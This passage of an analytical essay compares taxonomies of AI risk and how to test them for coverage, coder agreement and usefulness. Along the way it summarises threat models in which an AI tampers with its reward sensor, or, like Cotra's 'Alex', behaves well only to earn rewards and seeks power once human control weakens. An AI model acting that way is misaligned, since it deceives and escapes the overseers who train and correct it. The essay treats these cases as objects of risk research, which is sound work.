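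Despite its detail, the table barely separates some very different threats. CBRN and cyber offence differ only in entity, so a cyberattack by human hackers has the same seven values as the release of a pathogen, even though software updates help against the first and vaccines against the second. A cyberattack that an AI carries out alone also has the same values as an intentional AI takeover. The plain lists in the EU Code and OpenAI's frameworks distinguish all of these threats.

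Some of the coding is also disputable. Chin codes the reach of CBRN and sudden loss of control as internal, but both look external by the stated definition. A pandemic kills people who had nothing to do with the attack, and the example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction. For gradual loss of control, the text and the summary table disagree. Chin calls competency and order "variable" in the text, which makes the risk cover twelve combinations, but "competent" and "first-order" in the table, which makes it cover three. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that others may be useful.

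The dimensions are more useful one at a time. Chin attaches safeguards to most of their values, so a planner can look them up without having studied the particular risk. If several agents are involved, for example, the planner should map how they interact. If causes feed back on each other, traditional risk management may miss the problem, and a method that analyses the whole system will work better. Three of the seven dimensions help only when a risk is unusual, because their ordinary values ("single", "internal" and "first-order") have no safeguards attached. CBRN has all three of these values.

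### From a technical cause to catastrophe

A causal pathway describes what happens first in a threat and what follows from it, whereas a position on any number of axes describes the threat at one moment or as a whole.

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 post by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts threat models this way. It covers only threats in which misaligned AI leads to existential catastrophe, and for each it gives a technical cause of the misalignment and the path from there to catastrophe. A companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, describes ten threat models individually.

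The causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, a system exploits a flaw in how its developers measure success, like the hospital agent that shortened the waiting list by deleting patients from it. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct, but the system learns a different goal from the intended one because both earned the same feedback during training. The difference between the two goals appears only in new situations. A threat model can involve both causes.

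Eight of the ten threat models lead to power-seeking by a misaligned AI. Five of those involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, two involve only goal misgeneralisation, and one involves only specification gaming. The other two, the Production Web and Christiano's story about measurable targets, start from specification gaming and lead to catastrophe through interactions between several systems.

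Christiano's story is there partly because the reviewers chose to analyse a version without power-seeking. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, his later comments suggest that he imagined some power-seeking in it. The reviewers left it out partly to make the story as different as possible from the other threat models. This is a sensible way to cover a wider range of threats, but it means that the grid includes one Christiano may not have had in mind.

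*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023), which an intern at the organisation EffiSciences wrote, calls the classification inadequate because its technical causes need finer distinctions. One dispute is over how to classify a threat model by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose developers reward an AI for keeping a room at a certain temperature, as measured by a sensor. The AI cannot tell at first whether the reward depends on the room's actual temperature or on the sensor's reading. It experiments, finds that the reward depends on the reading, and tampers with the sensor. Kenton and colleagues call this specification gaming, while the intern thinks it is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

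Kenton and colleagues seem to be right about this case. If the problem were misgeneralisation, developers could help by training the AI in situations where the room and the sensor disagree. Here that training would make the problem worse, because the reward always follows the sensor. Still, two careful readers disagreed about the cause of a fairly simple example and would have recommended different research.

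The stronger criticism is that the causes are all technical. Most of the threat models also assume that society fails to take precautions, and the intern found that competitive pressure was the most commonly mentioned factor. Even if researchers learned how to build aligned AI, a company in a hurry could neglect to use their methods. The Production Web, for example, can reasonably be classed as specification gaming, since its firms pursue a poor imitation of what people want, but competition drives the scenario throughout.

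Kenton and colleagues could answer that their review was meant to help people choose alignment research, which addresses technical causes. Someone with a different purpose should add a social cause to the pathway. The intern adds one and also sorts the threat models into three classes, by whether they depend mainly on society's failures, on dangers inherent in intelligence, or on the current direction of AI development. The intern warns that this classification may be the least accurate part of the document.

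### Probabilities along the way

Breaking a threat into steps also lets people estimate the probability of each one. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the DeepMind review summarises. His argument has six claims. The first is that highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power will become possible and affordable to build by 2070, and the last is that their disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5% for all six being true.

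Readers can then disagree with one step and see how that changes the result. Carlsmith put the first claim at 65%. Anyone who now considers it certain can divide his overall estimate of 5% by 0.65 and get nearly 8%, without changing the other estimates.

Multiplying the probabilities can also make the total too low. *Threat Model Literature Review* notes that people are reluctant to give any claim a probability close to 100%. If all six steps were practically certain but a cautious forecaster gave each one 90%, the product would be only 53%. Carlsmith also regarded 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without following these six steps.

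Ajeya Cotra's threat model, also in the review, has no overall probability but makes its assumptions unusually clear. A company trains an AI called Alex on many tasks, rewarding it when human evaluators approve. Alex becomes a good planner and learns how its training works. It then behaves well because good behaviour earns rewards, and seeks power once human control weakens. Cotra assumes that companies race to build such systems, that this kind of training keeps producing more capable ones, and that companies take only the obvious precautions. Readers who doubt the last assumption can argue that evaluators might catch Alex if the company looked harder for deception.

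### Where to intervene

Alex and the sensor-tampering AI would fall in the same cell of the two-axis table, since each is a single AI system acting on its own goal. But their pathways differ, so developers could intervene at different points. They could protect the sensor in one case, and in the other look for signs of deception in Alex before giving it more authority.

Chin's pathways have the same advantage over the seven dimensions. Each runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, an attacker uses the tool to design and produce an agent, and the agent's release starts a pandemic. Early measures limit what the tool can do, and later ones make a pandemic less likely or less deadly. The cyber pathway also has a capable model and an attacker near its beginning, but its later measures are stronger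 computer defences and ways to limit the damage, so it is easy to tell apart two threats that were almost identical in the table.

The best place to intervene differs greatly between pathways. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts nearly all the measures early, such as stopping development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated AI research, because few options remain once a hostile superintelligence is free. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is an AI that does many jobs well, which is what most customers want, so early restrictions are hard to justify. Most measures come later and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. For geopolitical risk, the useful measures concern relations between states and have little to do with AI itself.

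Pathways also clarify Ngo's comparison of misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. On a diagram, the two would start as separate paths and then merge. Monitoring works for both because it comes after the paths merge, while refusals come earlier and work only for misuse.

Chin says that each causal pathway represents a single scenario and leaves out other plausible ones. The biological pathway starts with a design tool, so it omits an attacker who relies on a chatbot for laboratory advice. It also omits a leak from a well-run laboratory. Sudden loss of control is even harder to represent as a pathway, because people who warn of an AI takeover usually argue that it would be the default result of building superintelligence and do not describe the physical steps. Chin had to take the steps from a work of fiction, in which the AI makes bioweapons and builds drones. Preventing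 those steps would do little to stop a system that could find others.

The same problem can arise without a clever opponent. Critch told the Production Web story in three versions that all end the same way. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the other firms, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the automated firms, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind.

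Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

A planner who had read only the first version might try to protect managers' jobs, and automation would then begin with the engineers instead. Critch therefore suggests looking for the pressure that pushes the process toward the same outcome, which in all three versions is competition to produce more. Reducing that pressure would affect every version. He also wants each AI system to have a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and thinks both interventions are arguably necessary. He leaves open how much competition would be tolerable, and what would convince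 firms in a given industry that a new arrangement was more cooperative than their current one.

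## Testing a taxonomy for coverage, agreement and usefulness

People who publish taxonomies usually don't test them. *An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch et al., 2022) examined 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems research, which studies how organisations use computing. Only 34% of the articles evaluated a taxonomy. The most common method was to show that the categories could describe some real examples, which is a weak test when the author also picks the examples.

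A stricter test of a taxonomy would measure coverage (whether every threat has a place), agreement (whether different people put the same threat in the same place), and usefulness (whether the taxonomy changes what people notice or do). Researchers have published a fair amount about coverage of AI risks, less about agreement, and very little about usefulness.

### Published criteria

Much of this research follows Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, or axes, each with at least two values that are exhaustive and mutually exclusive. A useful taxonomy should also have five qualities:

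- **Concise:** it has few enough dimensions for people to keep in mind, perhaps seven plus or minus two.
- **Robust:** it has enough dimensions to tell the objects apart. One dimension with two values usually won't do.
- **Comprehensive:** it has a place for every known object, or at least for every object in a fair sample.
- **Extendible:** people can add dimensions and values when new kinds of object appear.
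- **Explanatory:** an object's position tells you something useful about it, without recording every detail.

Making a taxonomy more concise tends to make it less robust. "Accident or misuse" is as concise as a taxonomy can be, but it is not robust. However, adding dimensions does not guarantee robustness. Chin's taxonomy has seven, which is in the middle of the suggested range, and it still barely separates a cyberattack from the release of a pathogen. The choice of dimensions therefore matters more than their number.

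Nickerson and colleagues advise choosing a taxonomy's dimensions to suit its purpose. Someone classifying computers by processing power will record memory and processor speed, while someone interested in how people use them will record the screen and keyboard.

They also suggest checking that every value applies to at least one object. This rule applies to single values, not combinations, so a grid can pass it with most of its cells empty. They admit that a taxonomy could meet all these conditions and still be useless. The only sufficient condition for usefulness they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they concede is circular.

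### What 74 documents cover

The largest study of coverage is the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. Their search for existing classifications of AI risk found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions which records to show next, and stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. The search, citations and expert suggestions produced 43 suitable documents, and later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74.

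Besides the variables for entity, intent and timing, the Repository has a second taxonomy that sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Slattery and colleagues first tried to sort the risks in their database into six areas from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Many did not fit, especially failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers. They revised the categories and tried again until all the relevant risks fit. The final taxonomy has seven domains, such as "misinformation", divided into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

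Anyone can test a taxonomy this way on a smaller scale by taking a list of threats not used to build it, trying to place each one, and counting how many fit no category or more than one. An "other" category makes the test too easy, so the count should include threats placed there. In *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news reports, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that incidents labelled "other" may be signs of an emerging risk and not just labelling errors.

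The documents in the Repository covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than 75% discussed AI safety failures or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% mentioned risks from interactions among several AI systems, and 3% (two documents) mentioned the welfare and rights of AI systems.

A low score can reflect a reasonable choice of scope. A taxonomy of catastrophic risks, for example, has good reason to leave out profanity, which the Repository counts under "exposure to toxic content". A high score doesn't prove that a taxonomy is complete, because the 24 subdomains came from the same documents that are being scored. If all 74 documents missed a threat, the omission would not lower any of their scores. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper devoted entirely to gradual disempowerment would probably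 not have qualified.

Koessler and Schuett (2023) think in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that complete coverage is rarely possible in practice. They recommend that companies keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and update them regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Keeping more than one is sensible provided they differ in more than their labels, because a second list compiled from the same literature would have much the same gaps.

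### Why counting mentions does not measure danger

As Slattery and colleagues point out, the Repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is, so its percentages are not a ranking of risks. If twenty authors copied "privacy" from earlier lists, the count for privacy would rise by twenty even though people's data was no less safe than before. A third document on AI welfare would raise that subject's count by half, but the increase would not be new evidence about whether AI systems can suffer.

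Ranking risks by recorded incidents gives a different order from ranking them by expert judgement. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares the two kinds of ranking for 20 candidate risks. Experts put prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that take over a model's behaviour) first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked second in that data and thirteenth among the experts.

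Neither ranking is definitive. A company may not notice or disclose a successful prompt injection, while journalists can easily find false statements by a chatbot. The incident ranking was also very uncertain, and prompt injection could plausibly have ranked anywhere from fourth to eighteenth.

News coverage has its own bias, because some incidents get many more reports than others. Zhang and colleagues grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Nearly 30% of the incidents had a single report, and one had 151. Counting reports would therefore give that incident 151 times the weight of an incident reported once. Even a perfect count of incidents would be of little use for assessing the threats that worry many AI safety researchers most, such as an AI system taking over a country, which has not happened.

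### Whether the source axis fits

The Repository can also be used to check the source-of-threat axis. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks they coded to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classified the remaining 20% as "other".

These figures reflect how authors write about risks, because the coders followed each document's wording. A risk counts as human if the document describes a developer choosing poor training data, but as AI if it describes a model becoming biased because its data was incomplete, although both could describe the same event. A government therefore can't use the near-equal split to decide whether to spend more on controlling people or machines.

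Combining entity with intent reveals more. The figures in the table are the Repository's, summed across all stages of a system's life. They total 95% because the Repository's published figures omit combinations below 2%.

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 12% |

Under the catalogue writer's rule, a threat belongs at one end of the axis only if humans or an AI system wanted the outcome. Only the 23% and the 8% fit that rule, together slightly less than a third of the risks. The true share is probably lower, because the Repository's "intentional" includes outcomes that people expected but did not want. So an axis of intent has no clear position for most of the risks in the literature.

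An axis based on whose decisions led to the harm works much better, since about 80% of the risks are attributed to either a human or an AI. It still needs a rule for the other fifth, which includes both risks from interactions between humans and AI systems and risks whose source is unclear in the original document. Only the risks from interactions belong in the middle of the axis.

The Repository covers all kinds of AI risk, including discrimination and leaks of personal data. In a list limited to catastrophes, deliberate attacks and AI systems with their own goals would probably make up a larger share, so the intent axis might fit better.

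### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people each label the same 100 incidents as caused by "humans" or "AI", and give the same label to 80 of them. That sounds good, but some of the matches would have happened by chance. If each person uses the two labels equally often, random labelling would produce about 50 matches. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

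Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. The coders achieved 30 of the 50 possible matches beyond those expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose each person labels 90 of the 100 incidents "human". By chance they would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Their 80 matches are slightly fewer than expected by chance, so kappa falls to about −0.11. Reporting only "80% agreement" would hide the difference between these two cases.

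Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users can apply their categories reliably. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. They list this as a limitation and recommend a study with outside coders.

Others have since applied the categories to incidents. For RiskNet, a language model labelled 2,285 incidents by domain, cause and level of risk. Two experts then checked each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". But both experts started from the model's labels, so some of their agreement may come from leaving those labels unchanged. The kappa also covers all the labels together, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed much more on some labels, such as whether a system was already in use, than on others,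 such as who caused the harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reported higher agreement, using a codebook written before labelling began. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 9,001 incidents, using the Repository's 24 subdomains for the type of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels matched a human coder's with a kappa of 0.92, again across several kinds of label. On the type of risk alone, Opus and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. This is encouraging, though two models from the same company might well make the same mistakes.

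Careful coders can easily disagree about which subdomain a risk belongs in. If employers and governments replace people with AI until most citizens have neither wages nor influence, the risk could be coded as "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", "loss of human agency and autonomy" or "power centralization". Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, while acknowledging that many risks span several. A codebook can make coders choose the same subdomain more often, but the other two would still be relevant.

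Causes may be harder to label than harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, used both kinds of categories. Before discussing their differences, the coders reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm in a sample of 150 incidents, but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed. This is to be expected, since reporters usually know who was hurt but often have to guess why. The result suggests that people may also struggle to agree when classifying threats by cause, although one study of incidents involving children is limited evidence.

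No published study appears to have measured agreement on the two axes. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that readers would disagree on the concentration axis, because one careful reader could count the agents as a single actor and another could count them as hundreds. Even an arbitrary written rule about what counts as an actor would probably raise the kappa.

Anyone who runs this test should decide beforehand how to treat near misses. "One actor", "a few actors" and "diffuse" form an ordered scale, and a weighted kappa can count neighbouring values as a smaller disagreement than opposite ends. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Their kappa was 0.74 with the weighting they had chosen in advance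 and 0.53 without weighting. With so few items, changing a single rating would have moved the weighted figure by about 0.13. The ten threats in the two-axis table would also be too few for a stable result.

High agreement also doesn't show that a taxonomy is useful. Raters would reach a perfect kappa with Critch and Russell's joke taxonomy, which sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

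### Whether a taxonomy helps anyone

The best evidence that a taxonomy is useful comes from research that has used one. Allmendinger and colleagues used the Repository's categories to compare AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents, and in half of those incidents the company had never disclosed that type of risk.

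Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

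Nobody could have made this comparison without sorting the incidents and the filings into the same categories. The taxonomy therefore meets a test that Nickerson and colleagues suggest for taxonomies used in discovery, which is whether they let people make observations that were impossible before. The gap appears at every level of detail, but its size depends partly on the categories. The share of incidents that companies missed is 50% with the 24 subdomains, 42% with the seven broad domains, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure.

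*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It uses common categories to sort incidents, risks in the Repository, and risks that developers mention in their model documentation. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, it found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. Both studies used a taxonomy to find neglected risks among those already listed somewhere. Neither used one to find a new threat or tracked what companies did with the findings.

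Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the auditing firm Eticas, argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that a taxonomy is useful if someone can turn each named risk into a test, a measurement and a grade. They demonstrate the process on leaks of personal information, using published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model never disclosed email addresses from its context when it had seen no examples of such disclosure, but it did so in 51% of trials after one example and 84% after three. Eticas gave it an E, the lowest grade.

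This standard also gives a clear rule for dividing categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk in two if assessing it takes two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. But the rule favours risks that an auditor can test in one system. A taxonomy built this way could leave out even a serious arms race or loss of citizens' influence over time, because neither happens inside a single product. The paper also includes only the authors' own demonstration, and does not compare audits done with and without the taxonomy.

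No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who use an AI risk taxonomy find more threats, or make better decisions, than people who do not. Koessler and Schuett say that taxonomies help companies avoid blind spots, but they took this from an international standard on risk assessment and did not measure it. The people who credited their own grids with revealing new threats could not know what they would have found without them. The catalogue writer, for instance, was also thinking about the subject for the third time in a year, which could also explain the new finds.

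Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Kundisch and colleagues suggest that an evaluation should test whether people do a task better with the taxonomy than without it. A researcher could give several teams the same background reading and an afternoon to look for threats. Half the teams would get a blank grid and the rest a blank sheet of paper. Judges who did not know which teams had the grid would then count the threats that were plausible and new. They would have to judge plausibility strictly to exclude entries like Yampolskiy's alien signal.

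In the same session, the researcher could test whether the grid affects decisions by asking every team to divide a fixed budget among safeguards at the start and again at the end. If the teams with the grid moved no more money than the others, the grid probably did not change their priorities. If they moved more, the judges would still have to decide whether the new budgets were better.
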